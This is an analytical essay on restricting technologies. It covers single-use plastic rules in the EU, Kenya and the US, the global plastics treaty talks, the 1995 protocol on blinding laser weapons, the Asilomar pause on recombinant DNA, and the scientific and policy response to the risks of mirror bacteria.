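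If a plastic bag does 5 cents of harm, only some uses are worth that harm. A shopper who would pay at most 2 cents for a bag takes one because it is free, even though the harm to her neighbours is greater than her benefit. Another shopper, who has left his own bag at home and has a long walk in the rain, would gladly pay 30 cents. A 5-cent charge stops only the first shopper, while a ban stops both. The ban is the better policy only if most people are like the first shopper, a charge would be too hard to collect, or substitutes are so good that the second shopper loses very little. Substitutes therefore matter more in this case than they would if every use of the product did serious harm.

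The calculation leaves out harms that are hard to price, such as a turtle choking on a bag. It also counts every bag equally, although the bag that blocks a drain does more damage than those before it. But shoppers cannot know which bag that will be, so the average is a fair guide to the damage each of them risks causing.

Thin plastic bags can become litter even when shoppers put them in a bin, because they blow out of bins, lorries and landfill sites. Some people would rather punish those who drop litter than restrict the product, since a shopper who bins her bag has done nothing wrong. That argument is reasonable for heavy items, but weaker for thin bags. It is also very difficult to catch people who drop litter, and much easier to check what a shop hands out.

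A legal rule also helps shopkeepers who would like to stop giving out bags but fear losing customers to rivals, because the rivals have to stop too. Even if some shops break the rule, it still reduces the harm.

### How the European directive sorts products

European Union lawmakers started from counts of litter on beaches. Single-use plastics made up half of the items, and fishing gear another 27%. The directive covers only the single-use products found most often, which together account for about 86% of the single-use plastic on European beaches. Lawmakers then sorted these products mainly by whether alternatives were available.

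| Product | Substitutes in 2019 | Main rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straws, cutlery, plates, drink stirrers, cotton bud sticks, balloon sticks | Available and affordable | Ban on sale from July 2021 |
| Cups and takeaway food containers made of expanded polystyrene | Available | Ban on sale from July 2021 |
| Other plastic cups and takeaway food containers | Not yet readily available | Lower consumption in 2026 than in 2022; producers pay for waste and litter |
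| Plastic drinks bottles of up to three litres | Not readily available | Collection of 77% by 2025 and 90% by 2029; attached caps; recycled content |
| Cigarette filters containing plastic | Expected from future innovation | Producers pay for litter; labels |
| Wet wipes | Not readily available | Producers pay for litter; labels |

A wooden fork or a paper plate is cheap and good enough for one meal. A plastic cup is harder to replace, because paper soaks through unless the manufacturer lines it, usually with plastic. The directive counts a partly plastic product as plastic, so a paper cup with a plastic lining counts as a plastic cup, and the ban on plastic plates also covers paper plates coated with plastic.

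For cups and food containers, governments must achieve an "ambitious and sustained reduction" in consumption by 2026 compared with 2022. They can set national targets, make shops offer reusable containers or forbid them to give away disposable ones. The directive sets no minimum reduction, so a government could claim success after a small one. The European Commission's *Member States' reporting on single-use plastic (SUP) items and on fishing gear* (2026) provides the first figures. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission notes uneven progress between countries on single-use plastics*, companies put 17 billion cups and 111 billion food containers on the market in 2022. The Commission will use these numbers as the baseline.

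Producer charges require companies that sell takeaway containers, bottles, bags, wipes or filtered cigarettes to pay for campaigns against littering and for cleaning up litter from their products. The charges may not exceed the cost of an efficient clean-up. They resemble the 5-cent charge in the example above, except that the producer pays first and then decides how much to pass on to customers.

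The clearest figures are for the rules on bottles. According to EUWID's *EU report shows progress and disparities in SUPD implementation*, member states collected 71% of plastic drinks bottles separately in 2022, compared with a target of 77% for 2025. Miljö & Utveckling's *Här är EU-länderna som redan klarat plastmålen* lists ten countries that had already reached that target, six of which had reached 90%. The Commission attributes high collection rates largely to deposit schemes, in which customers pay a little extra for a bottle and get the money back when they return it. This is plausible because a deposit gives people a reason to pick up even a bottle that someone else dropped. But deposits cannot explain every high rate, since Poland is among the six and had no national deposit scheme until 2025.

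None of these rules limits the development of plastics. The directive relies on further development, and its preamble calls for faster innovation to produce cigarette filters without plastic. The Commission must also report on progress towards a standard for plastics that break down in the sea completely and quickly enough not to harm marine life. For now, plastics made from plants or designed to biodegrade still count as plastic, so the ban also covers straws made from maize-based plastic. Chemically unmodified natural polymers are exempt.

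The rule on oxo-degradable plastic comes closest to banning a technology. This plastic contains additives that make it crumble into tiny fragments, and manufacturers promoted it as a solution to litter. Lawmakers concluded that it does not properly biodegrade, that it spoils the recycling of ordinary plastic and that nobody has proved any environmental benefit. They banned all products made from it, whatever their purpose, although the ban covers only sale.

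### Kenya's criminal ban

Kenya chose a much harsher rule. In March 2017, its environment minister announced a ban on the use, manufacture and import of all plastic bags for commercial and household packaging in The Kenya Gazette's *Gazette Notice No. 2356* (2017). The ban took effect six months after the minister signed it. It also applies to shoppers who use the bags, whereas the European rule on straws applies only to the company that first supplies them.

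Offenders face at least one year in prison or a fine of at least 2 million shillings (about 20,000 dollars at the time), Kabale and Anyango (2017) reported in *It's Sh4m fine for those who flout plastics ban* a few days before the ban began. The maximum is four years or 4 million shillings, and a court can impose both a fine and a prison term. NEMA called these penalties "commensurate to the crime".

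It is hard to agree with NEMA in the case of a shopper with one bag. If the average bag does a few cents' worth of damage, a year in prison is far out of proportion. A defender could answer that the police catch very few offenders, so only a large penalty will deter the rest. With a 1 in 100,000 chance of being caught, a fine of 2 million shillings amounts to an expected cost of 20 shillings a bag, about what a stiff charge at the till might be. But the person who is caught is still punished for harm that thousands of others did. Large penalties also give corrupt officers more leverage to demand bribes. On the first day of the ban, people in Nairobi complained on social media that police were stopping vehicles to search for bags and demanding bribes, according to AFP's *Kenya bans plastic bags in bid to fight pollution* (2017).

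The same report describes long supermarket queues and customers leaving with their shopping in boxes or in their arms. The ban was the government's third attempt in ten years, and most people supported it despite the disruption because they saw discarded bags everywhere. The government suggested bags made of sisal, cloth, paper or papyrus instead.

Kenya also avoided a loophole that weakened some American bans. NEMA's *Effecting the Gazette Notice on the Ban on Plastic Bags* explains that carrier bags of any thickness are illegal, so shops could not switch to heavier plastic ones. NEMA describes industrial packaging as the only exemption, but *Kenya Plastic Bag Ban Notice No. 2356*, a review by the University of Portsmouth's Revolution Plastics Institute, gives a longer list that includes bin liners, medical waste bags and food packaging. The review rates the evidence on the policy as moderate.

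The threat of prison has not ended the trade in banned bags. In allAfrica's *Nema Warns Sellers, Makers and Importers of Plastic Bags* (2025), the regulator expressed concern that people were again importing, making and selling the bags, eight years after the ban began. Kenyans.co.ke's *Kenyans Risk Ksh4 Million Fine as NEMA Begins Crackdown* reports that the regulator responded with new inspections. The ban therefore needs continuing enforcement, but it has not necessarily failed, since there may still be far fewer illegal bags than supermarkets once gave away.

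### Bag rules and litter on American shores

The best evidence on whether bag rules reduce litter comes from the United States, which has no national policy. By the end of 2023, about 116 million Americans, one in three, lived under a state, county or town rule on plastic bags, while others lived in the 17 states that bar local governments from making one. Researchers can therefore compare places with and without rules within the same country.

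Earlier researchers had mostly used shops' checkout records, which showed that customers took fewer thin plastic bags but more paper, reusable and thick plastic ones. The records did not show whether less plastic ended up on beaches. Papp and Oremus (2025), in *Plastic bag bans and fees reduce harmful bag litter on shorelines*, used counts of each type of litter collected by volunteers cleaning coasts, rivers and lakes. Their data cover 45,067 clean-ups between 2016 and 2023 and 182 bag rules that began in 2017 or later.

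Plastic bags were becoming more common in litter almost everywhere. They made up 4.5% of the items that volunteers collected over the whole period, but 6.7% in 2023. Because this trend would have made a simple before-and-after comparison misleading, Papp and Oremus used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that adopted a rule with the change in places that did not.

Suppose bags make up 4% of the litter in each of two towns. The first town has no rule, and the share rises to 7%. The second introduces a bag charge, and the share rises to 5.5%. If the second town would otherwise have followed the first, the charge kept the share 1.5 percentage points lower than it would have been. Someone who looked only at the second town would see the increase and might think the charge had made things worse.

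Papp and Oremus made this comparison with five statistical models and found that bag rules cut the share of bags by 25 to 47% relative to places without rules. These percentages are relative to the average share of 4.5%, so the effect is about 1 to 2 percentage points. The share still rose both in places with rules and in places without them. "It's not eliminating the problem — it's just making it grow more slowly," Oremus says in UDaily's *Efficacy of plastic bag bans*.

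#### How far to trust the result

The method assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the rules. Nobody can observe that directly, but the researchers found no sign that places about to adopt a rule were already diverging from the others in the three years before it took effect. The gap appeared after the rules began and widened over the following five years. The researchers also left out 2020 and 2021, in case the pandemic had distorted the results, and the results still held.

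Another check used litter that bag rules should not affect. Volunteers in towns with bag rules did not find relatively fewer bottles, straws and food containers, which they should have if the towns were simply becoming tidier. A general campaign against litter is therefore an unlikely explanation for the decline in bags, but a local campaign aimed only at bags could still explain it.

To check whether shoppers avoided the rules by going to the next town and dropping their bags there, the researchers left nearby areas out of the main comparison and examined them separately. They found no statistically significant effect in those areas. Bag rules also did not change the total number of items collected, which suggests that the share of bags did not fall just because volunteers found more of everything else. Among the more uniform clean-ups, the number of bags each volunteer collected fell too.

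Most of the average effect came from shorelines where bags had been a serious problem, making up 13.2% of litter on average before the rules. Where bags were already rare, the rules had no visible effect. A government whose beaches have few bags may therefore gain little from adopting similar rules.

The rules' effect on wildlife is less certain. Estimates suggest that volunteers found entangled animals 30 to 37% less often where bag rules applied, but the estimates are so imprecise that the true effect could be zero.

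#### Charges, full bans and partial bans

Charges for plastic bags seem to have reduced litter more than bans did. Papp and Oremus call this evidence suggestive, because few places had charges and several of those were inland, where conditions may differ. Partial bans, which forbid only thin bags, had the smallest and least certain effect.

If charges do work better, that would be welcome, because they also leave people free to buy a bag when they badly need one. However, their effect does not always last. Charges reduced bag use in England, Scotland, Wales and Buenos Aires, but in South Africa the reduction was only temporary. A charge may need to rise if people stop noticing it or inflation makes it trivial.

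### Thicker bags and other substitutes

California's first statewide ban, which voters approved in 2016, shows what can go wrong with a partial ban. It stopped large shops from giving out thin plastic bags but let them sell thicker ones for at least 10 cents, on the theory that customers would reuse them many times. Many customers treated them as disposable. Because each bag contained far more plastic, Californians threw away a greater weight of plastic bags than before the ban. In 2024 the state passed a law that ended the exemption at the start of 2026.

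If a thick bag contains five times as much plastic as a thin one, a customer has to use it more than five times before it saves any plastic. If she uses it only twice, she has used two and a half times as much plastic as two thin bags contain.

Papp and Oremus point out that a partial ban could still reduce litter without reducing plastic use, because thicker bags are less likely to blow away. Whether California's first ban did more good than harm depends on whether its purpose was to keep beaches clean or to use less plastic. Legislators wanted both, but the exemption served the second aim badly.

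Other American states have set different rules. New Jersey also limits single-use paper bags, while Oregon requires shops to charge at least 5 cents for a thick plastic bag, according to Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union. The European directive has a similar problem because it exempts plastic products designed for repeated use. A company can make a fork slightly sturdier and call it reusable, and inspectors then have to decide whether anyone would wash it and use it again.

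Substitutes made from other materials also harm the environment. Growing cotton takes land, water and fertiliser, and making paper takes energy. A study published by England's Environment Agency in 2011 estimated that a shopper must use a cotton bag 131 times before it does less damage to the climate than thin plastic bags used once each. The figure for a paper bag was three, but many paper bags don't last that long. It makes sense for someone who already owns a cotton bag to keep using it, but a shopper who buys a new one every month would do less damage to the climate by using thin plastic bags.

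Environmental comparisons of plastic bags and their alternatives usually leave out litter, which was the reason for the rules. Thin plastic bags are light, so they take little energy to make but are easily carried into rivers. Weighing seabird deaths against carbon dioxide emissions requires deciding how much each matters. The comparison also depends on how people reused the old bags. Many used them to line their bins, and some buy bin bags instead once shops stop giving them out.

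If cafés respond to the European directive's ban on plastic cutlery and plates by switching to wooden forks, less plastic reaches the sea, but customers throw away as many forks as before. The directive states a preference for reusable products. When the Commission reviews the directive, it must, where possible, compare the banned products with their substitutes over their whole life cycles.

### Litter on European beaches

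European beaches have become cleaner. *European Coastline Macro Litter Trends 2015–2021* (2025), by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares surveys of 253 beaches in 16 countries. Surveyors walk a stretch of beach, usually 100 metres, and count every piece of litter larger than about 2.5 centimetres, along with small recognisable items such as cigarette ends.

| Items per 100 metres of beach | 2015–16 | 2020–21 | Change |
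| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All litter | 287 | 203 | −29% |
| Single-use plastics | 88 | 53 | −40% |
| Plastic bags | 10 | 6 | −40% |
| Fishing gear | 5 | 4 | −20% |

These are median values, which reduce the influence of a few extremely dirty beaches. (The report's abstract gives the fall in plastic bags as 20%, but its tables give 40%.) Results also differed greatly between seas. Litter fell by 45% on the Baltic coast, to 16 items per 100 metres, below the 20 that European governments have agreed to treat as acceptable. On the Black Sea coast it fell from 973 to 684, but these figures are so uncertain statistically that litter there might have increased.

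These figures do not show that the directive's sales ban worked, because the ban applied only from 3 July 2021, and 18 of the 24 months in the later period came before that date. Even after it, shops could still sell old stock, and several governments had not yet passed the necessary laws.

The figures for plastic bags also suggest other causes. Bag litter fell as steeply as single-use plastic litter in general, although the directive does not ban bags. Most of the decline came by 2019–20, when surveyors found seven bags per 100 metres, down from ten. European countries had begun to charge for bags or limit them in other ways years earlier, under a different law.

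The Joint Research Centre itself credits several causes, including older laws on the marine environment, local rules, public awareness and voluntary changes by companies. The pandemic may have contributed by keeping visitors away from beaches. It also seems to have disrupted the counting, since member states submitted 1,325 surveys for 2019 but 950 for 2020.

The directive may still have had some effect before July 2021. Governments adopted it in 2019, and a supermarket that knew it would have to give up plastic plates in two years had a reason to change suppliers early. The Joint Research Centre says that companies reduced their use of some plastics partly because of upcoming laws. The American researchers could compare towns with and without bag rules, but the beach survey has no comparison group of similar beaches outside the directive's reach, so it cannot separate this effect from the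 others. Later surveys will be more informative because they will cover years when the ban was fully in force.

### Enforcement and the review of the directive

National governments, rather than the European Union, enforce the directive. They have to write it into their own law, set penalties and check compliance, and many were late in doing so. VATupdate's *Circular economy commission takes action to reduce waste from single use plastics* (2022) lists 11 member states, including France, Poland and Denmark, against which the European Commission took legal steps because they had not shown that they had fully written the directive into national law.

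Germany was not on that list, but its enforcement has been weak. State and local authorities are responsible for checking shops. The campaign group Deutsche Umwelthilfe accuses them of checking too little and has found banned plastic cutlery and plates on sale years after the ban began. The ban is harder to enforce because it covers only the first supply of a product. A shopkeeper can say that his forks are old stock, though this becomes less believable every year, and an inspector must then find out when a supplier first sold them.

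The Commission must evaluate the directive by July 2027 and may propose changes, including binding targets for cutting consumption. It opened a public consultation in December 2025. ERP, an organisation that helps producers meet their recycling obligations, reports in *SUPD Commission Advances Review with New Evaluation and Stakeholder Consultation* (2026) that a first evaluation found the directive had helped reduce marine litter. The evaluation also found that member states apply the rules unevenly and that some of the rules overlap with newer ones on packaging.

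In EDANA's *Joint Statement On The Single-Use Plastic Directive (SUPD) Evaluation* (2026), industry associations argue that the Commission has too little evidence to justify revising the directive. Several provisions do not apply yet, and governments reported their consumption of cups and containers in different ways, which makes the figures hard to compare. The associations also argue that a revision would take two or three years, during which companies would not know what to invest in. EDANA represents makers of nonwoven fabrics, which are used in wet wipes, so some of its members have money at stake.

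They are right about the data, and the directive's timetable is part of the problem. Governments have 18 months after the end of each year to report their figures, so the figures for 2026, the year of the reduction target, are not due until the middle of 2028. The Commission has to finish its evaluation a year earlier, so it will have to judge the reduction target without knowing whether governments met it.

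But the associations also claim that the current patchwork of national rules "fails to deliver proportionate environmental benefits". If the data are too poor to show that the directive works, they are also too poor to show that its benefits are out of proportion to its costs. Missing evidence is a reason to collect better data before making large changes, but a weak reason to delay enforcing bans that already apply or to let governments keep reporting in incompatible ways.

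The European Union has extended the same approach to packaging. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens packaging rules with bans on single-use items* reports that new rules took effect in August 2026 and that from 2030 they will ban some single-use packaging, such as ketchup sachets and miniature hotel shampoo bottles. As with straws, the Commission chose these items because more sustainable alternatives exist.

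### The talks on a global treaty

Plastic litter crosses borders, so a country that bans plastic forks may still find forks from neighbouring countries on its beaches. In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly therefore asked governments to negotiate a binding treaty on plastic pollution. According to EIN Presswire's *Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee on Plastic Pollution*, the treaty is supposed to address the full life cycle of plastic, including production, design and disposal. Negotiators expected the talks to take about two years.

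Governments have disagreed ever since about whether "full life cycle" includes a limit on plastic production. About 100 countries want such a limit. Saudi Arabia, Russia and other producers of oil and gas, the raw materials for most plastic, want the treaty to focus on waste and recycling. Talks in Busan, South Korea, ended without agreement in December 2024.

The case for a limit is that the amount of plastic reaching the sea depends on both the total amount of waste and the share that escapes. One estimate cited by Papp and Oremus puts that share at 2 to 5%. If governments cut it from 4% to 2% but people threw away twice as much, the same amount of plastic would reach the sea. The American evidence fits this concern, since bag rules slowed the growth of bag litter without reversing it. Papp and Oremus conclude that policies on production may be important, though they did not test any.

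Opponents reply that plastic does most of its damage when people manage waste badly, and that a limit on production would also affect syringes, water pipes and the wrapping that keeps food fresh. The European directive avoids the second problem by choosing products one at a time, according to what could replace them. A global limit on total production would be less selective, unless governments exempted essential uses or relied on higher prices to discourage the least valuable ones. Supporters answer that making plastic also causes harm through greenhouse gases and toxic chemicals, which better waste collection would not address.

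Governments tried again to agree on a plastics treaty in Geneva in August 2025 and failed. The chair's last draft acknowledged that current production levels were unsustainable but set no limit on production. Governments did not accept it even as a basis for further negotiation. The chair, Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador, resigned that autumn. Chemical Processing's *Countries Elect New Chair for Global Plastics Treaty Talks* (2026) reports that governments met in Geneva for one day, on 7 February 2026, and elected Julio Cordano, a Chilean diplomat, to replace him. They did not discuss the treaty's contents.

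Cordano brought the heads of delegations together informally in Nairobi in mid-2026 to look for compromises. Some observers suspected that he was dropping production, the most difficult subject, because his plan for the discussions did not list it. He denied this in The New Indian Express' *Plastic production, chemicals remain on negotiating table, says INC Chair* and said that governments could raise any issue. By October he thought a deal was possible at the next formal session, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026).

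That session is due in Nairobi in March 2027. In late November, *Plastikabkommen* (Jendrischik, 2026) still identified the limit on production as the main obstacle. KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* described governments as divided in December, after Cordano had offered them a new roadmap. Cordano wants every country to support the treaty and hopes to adopt it by consensus, which would let oil producers block a limit on production, as opponents of a landmine ban could in the talks that Canada bypassed. If the other governments went ahead without them, they could still restrict the plastic they make and import, but some of the largest producers would remain outside the treaty.

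## Blinding lasers, recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria

Armies already had tens of millions of landmines in store when governments banned them, and shops and customers relied on plastic bags every day before governments restricted them. People who limit a technology before it is in general use have less to undo, but they also have less evidence, because the technology has not yet hurt anyone. Molecular biologists set early limits on recombinant DNA in 1974, and governments did the same for blinding laser weapons in 1995. Since 2024 a group of scientists has tried to do so for mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet build.

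### The campaign against blinding lasers

Armies use lasers to measure distances and mark targets. A strong enough beam destroys part of the retina, and doctors cannot repair the damage. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, describes how governments came to ban lasers designed to blind people. She was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross and took part in the negotiations.

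In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare it illegal to use laser weapons against people. A few governments interested in such weapons objected, and most others thought the weapons were science fiction. But military journals suggested that engineers were developing them, so the Red Cross held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991.

The experts had no victims of laser weapons to study, so they relied on what physicists knew about lasers, what eye specialists knew about the retina, and what army surgeons and psychiatrists knew about soldiers disabled in other ways. At one meeting, they compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. That argument assumes that soldiers would use lasers instead of rifles, but they could use both.

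The moral objection to these weapons also differed from the objection to mines. A soldier aims a laser at a particular person, so it does not strike whoever comes along, and it does not kill. The Red Cross had to argue that some injuries are too cruel to inflict even on an enemy soldier, and many officials doubted that the law should set such a limit.

The campaign against blinding lasers got its opportunity when public outcry over landmines led governments to agree to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Sweden pressed them to leave room for a new protocol on another weapon. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol on lasers and only the United States opposed one. According to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, the American delegate Michael Matheson said that the difficulties for legitimate military lasers outweighed "any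 arguable humanitarian benefits".

That spring the Chinese company Norinco offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in South-East Asia. Its sales leaflet advertised that the device could injure the eyes of enemy soldiers. The American firm Lockheed-Sanders was preparing to manufacture the Laser Countermeasure System, which fitted on an M16 rifle. Its official purpose was to jam optical equipment, but it could permanently blind people from up to a kilometre away.

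Doswald-Beck thinks these products helped the campaign, because officials could no longer believe that the weapons were far in the future. In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of ten American programmes. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary in favour of a ban. On 1 September, three weeks before the review conference opened in Vienna, the Pentagon announced that it would support a ban.

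### What the laser protocol covers

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether blinding is their only purpose in combat or one of several. It also bans governments from transferring such weapons to anyone. Governments adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995, at a session where their talks on mines broke down.

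The negotiators disagreed about the word "specifically". The American delegation said the word would cover a weapon with blinding as only one of its functions, but the French delegation understood it to mean "exclusively". Under the French reading, a manufacturer could have escaped the ban by giving a blinding laser a second use. The Red Cross therefore urged the delegates to write the American meaning into the text, and they did.

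The protocol bans the use and transfer of blinding lasers, but not their development, production or stockpiling. Ten governments wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them. The ban on transfers still weakens the motive to manufacture the lasers, because a company in a country that has joined the protocol cannot export them.

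Armies may still use lasers to find ranges, mark targets and attack optical equipment, even if these sometimes blind people by accident, but governments must take "all feasible precautions" to avoid such accidents. Weapons designed only to dazzle people temporarily are also outside the ban, although Doswald-Beck warns that any laser that dazzles at one distance will blind at a shorter one. She also argues that nobody could honestly call it an accident when a laser aimed at binoculars blinds the person looking through them, because the laser does nothing to the binoculars themselves.

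The immediate results were encouraging. On 5 October 1995, the day the negotiators settled the wording, the Pentagon told the army to stop work on the Laser Countermeasure System. Norinco seems to have withdrawn its laser from sale. Doswald-Beck found no evidence in 1996 that anyone else was pursuing a laser weapon for use against people. But she was writing less than a year after the vote, her own organisation had campaigned for the ban, and a secret programme would have left little evidence.

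She describes the protocol as the first ban since 1868, when governments prohibited exploding bullets, on a weapon not yet used on the battlefield. The British navy had fitted a "Laser Dazzle Sight" to some ships in the early 1980s, but later gave it up.

Armies gave up fairly little under the protocol, because they kept the lasers they valued most. But the American rifle laser worked and was about to go into production when the government cancelled it, nine months after opposing any ban. Many of the abandoned projects in Maas's list, by contrast, failed because of cost or infighting. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have since tried to obtain a ban through the same convention.

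### Asilomar and the pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and splice it into another. Some were preparing to put foreign genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Nobody had fallen ill, but it was easy to imagine a bacterium with a toxin gene, or with DNA from a tumour-causing virus, infecting a laboratory worker and spreading.

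In July 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists around the world to postpone the experiments that worried it most. These would have given bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply inside bacteria. The committee could not legally enforce the request, but biologists generally complied.

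About 150 scientists then met at Asilomar in February 1975 and recommended replacing the pause with graded rules, under which more dangerous experiments would require stronger containment. A low-risk experiment might need only ordinary laboratory precautions, while a riskier one would need a sealed laboratory and a weakened strain of bacteria that could not survive outside it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into rules for the work it funded.

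NIH relaxed the rules within a few years, as laboratories gained experience and the feared infections did not appear. Pacific Standard's *As Technology Gets Better, Ethical Prohibitions on Genetically Modifying Human Embryos* describes the rules as largely still in place. That is fair for the system of safety reviews and containment levels, but many ordinary experiments now need far less protection than in 1976. In 1982, only seven years after Asilomar, the US Food and Drug Administration approved human insulin made by genetically engineered bacteria.

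The pause was a moratorium that ended as intended, after giving scientists time to assess the risks and agree on safety rules. Graded rules suited this technology because researchers could learn about the danger in small steps. They could splice a harmless gene into a weakened bacterium, see whether it survived outside the laboratory, and then decide how careful to be with the next experiment.

#### Scientists as judges in their own case

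Most of the people who set the limits at Asilomar wanted to do the experiments. Pacific Standard calls the restrictions minimal. They were mainly about keeping infectious material inside the laboratory, and none addressed the objections of critics who thought that nobody should do genetic engineering at all. One such critic, Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist whose research had helped to reveal the role of DNA, warned that "you cannot recall a new form of life".

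Defenders of Asilomar can say that few other people understood the experiments well enough to judge the risk, and that the scientists delayed their own work when no law required it. The scientists were also right that the work could be done safely. But that doesn't prove the procedure was good, because the same group could have been wrong, and people living near its laboratories would have shared the risk without having had any say. Safety was also only part of the dispute, since better safety measures don't address the objection that altering living things is wrong in principle.

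Pacific Standard describes the same pattern in research on human embryos. For decades scientific societies, universities and governments prohibited changing embryos' DNA. Biologists gave up little by complying, because the methods available in the 1980s would have caused many failed pregnancies and unhealthy babies. Then biologists began using CRISPR, a much more precise method of editing genes. In 2015 Chinese researchers used it on human embryos that could not have developed into babies. One group of scientists called for a moratorium, but another, including some organisers of Asilomar, recommended continuing the research in the laboratory. More than a dozen scientific and medical societies later sided with the second group, though they still opposed starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

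The article concludes that only safety concerns will hold such a technology back once it works. The societies' continued opposition to pregnancies does not refute this, since safety was one of their main reasons. A moratorium based only on safety gives people no reason to hold back once the safety problem is solved, so people with other objections need to include them in the terms for ending it.

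### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules are chiral, meaning they could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known organisms build their DNA from "right-handed" components and their proteins from "left-handed" ones. Chemists can already make some of these molecules in the opposite form. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of such reversed molecules. It could not evolve from ordinary life, because evolution would have to reverse all of them at once.

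In 2018 the US National Science Foundation held a workshop on new goals for synthetic biology, where one proposal was to create mirror cells. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended, recalls in DeMarco's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* that 80 or 90 specialists were in the room and "not one of us thought this was a bad idea". The following year the foundation awarded two grants, totalling nearly 4 million dollars, towards designing and building mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

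In December 2024 Glass and 37 other scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should build mirror bacteria. The group included two Nobel laureates and other researchers who had hoped to create them one day. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) write in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that most of them were sceptical of the danger at first.

1. A mirror bacterium could find food. *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, so a mirror version could too, and such nutrients are common in nature and inside animals. Engineers could also enable it to eat ordinary glucose.
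2. It could enter the body, because bacteria regularly slip through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs. The immune system normally kills them.
3. The immune system might not recognise it. Immune cells detect invaders partly by the shapes of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting-up that precedes an immune response, and did not reliably cause the body to make antibodies.
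4. Few natural enemies could control it. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators and natural antibiotics might not work on it either.
5. It could therefore spread like an invasive species and cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

Each step is uncertain, and Adamala and colleagues claim only that they cannot rule out the conclusion. According to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British government science advisers noted that reversed molecules might also make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells. Many disease-causing bacteria depend on molecules that fit their host, and a mirror bacterium's would not fit. Adamala and colleagues reply that a mirror bacterium might not need such molecules. If the immune system failed to respond, the bacterium could multiply in the fluids and tissues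 it had leaked into.

Engineers could try to make a mirror bacterium safe by making it depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories. But the bacterium might evolve to survive without the nutrient, and once someone had built a safe version, another scientist could remove the safeguard fairly easily. Mirror antibiotics might save some patients, but nobody could treat whole forests and oceans with them. For these reasons the paper opposes creating even a mirror bacterium with built-in safeguards.

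The argument is more persuasive because some of the scientists making it gave up a project of their own, whereas the scientists at Asilomar concluded that their work could continue. The earlier criticism still partly applies, however, because several of the scientists warning against mirror bacteria work on synthetic cells or mirror molecules, and they recommend no new restrictions on most of that research.

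### What researchers would lose

Mirror molecules make promising drugs because the body breaks them down slowly and the immune system largely ignores them. In *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, published in The Straits Times, members of the National University of Singapore give the example of etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients built almost entirely from right-handed amino acids. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid. A mirror bacterium could be used to manufacture such drugs, and Glass has argued that the techniques needed to build one would help the whole field of synthetic biology.

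Adamala and colleagues answer that chemists can make mirror molecules in other ways. If so, a ban on mirror bacteria would make drug companies somewhat less efficient but would block few drugs. The European Union reasoned the same way about substitutes for plastic forks, but here people have to judge the substitute before anyone has tried making the molecules with mirror bacteria.

The harder problem is deciding where to stop. A rule against the finished organism would come too late if laboratories already had all its parts. The proposed ban would therefore also cover making a complete set of mirror genes, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to start a cell. A further suggestion is to monitor purchases of the raw materials. Chemists could still make single mirror proteins. Scientists disagree about where, between one protein and a full set, useful research becomes dangerous. RAND's *Mirror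 life research trajectories* says there is no established way to identify which research to restrict and which merely to monitor.

Progress on ordinary synthetic cells makes this more urgent. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported that SpudCell, a cell they had assembled from non-living chemicals, could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The same methods might one day work with mirror parts, though SpudCell itself is not mirror life and, by the usual understanding, is not alive.

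### Policy since the warning

In February 2025 scientists, funders and policy-makers met at Asilomar, fifty years after the first conference there. Nearly 100 of them signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". Two people who co-wrote the *Science* article said in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. They also argued that self-restraint was not enough, because it would not bind an extremist group or a scientist who disagreed.

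More than 150 experts met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that June. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private American funder, has refused to pay for work to create mirror organisms, according to Particle News' *Scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning*. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to work out rules. UNESCO's bioethics committee has gone further, calling for a precautionary global moratorium.

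The United States took the most concrete step. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways. According to a footnote, this includes creating mirror organisms. A researcher who fails to recognise and report such work may lose federal funding for up to five years.

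This limits federal funding but does not prohibit the research. A university that receives federal money must report any such work funded by others. A company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and according to the policy, stopping privately funded work would require a further law. The policy also exempts purely computational research, unless it involves a foreign country or institution on a list of concern. A scientist could therefore use federal money to design a mirror organism on a computer, but not to build it.

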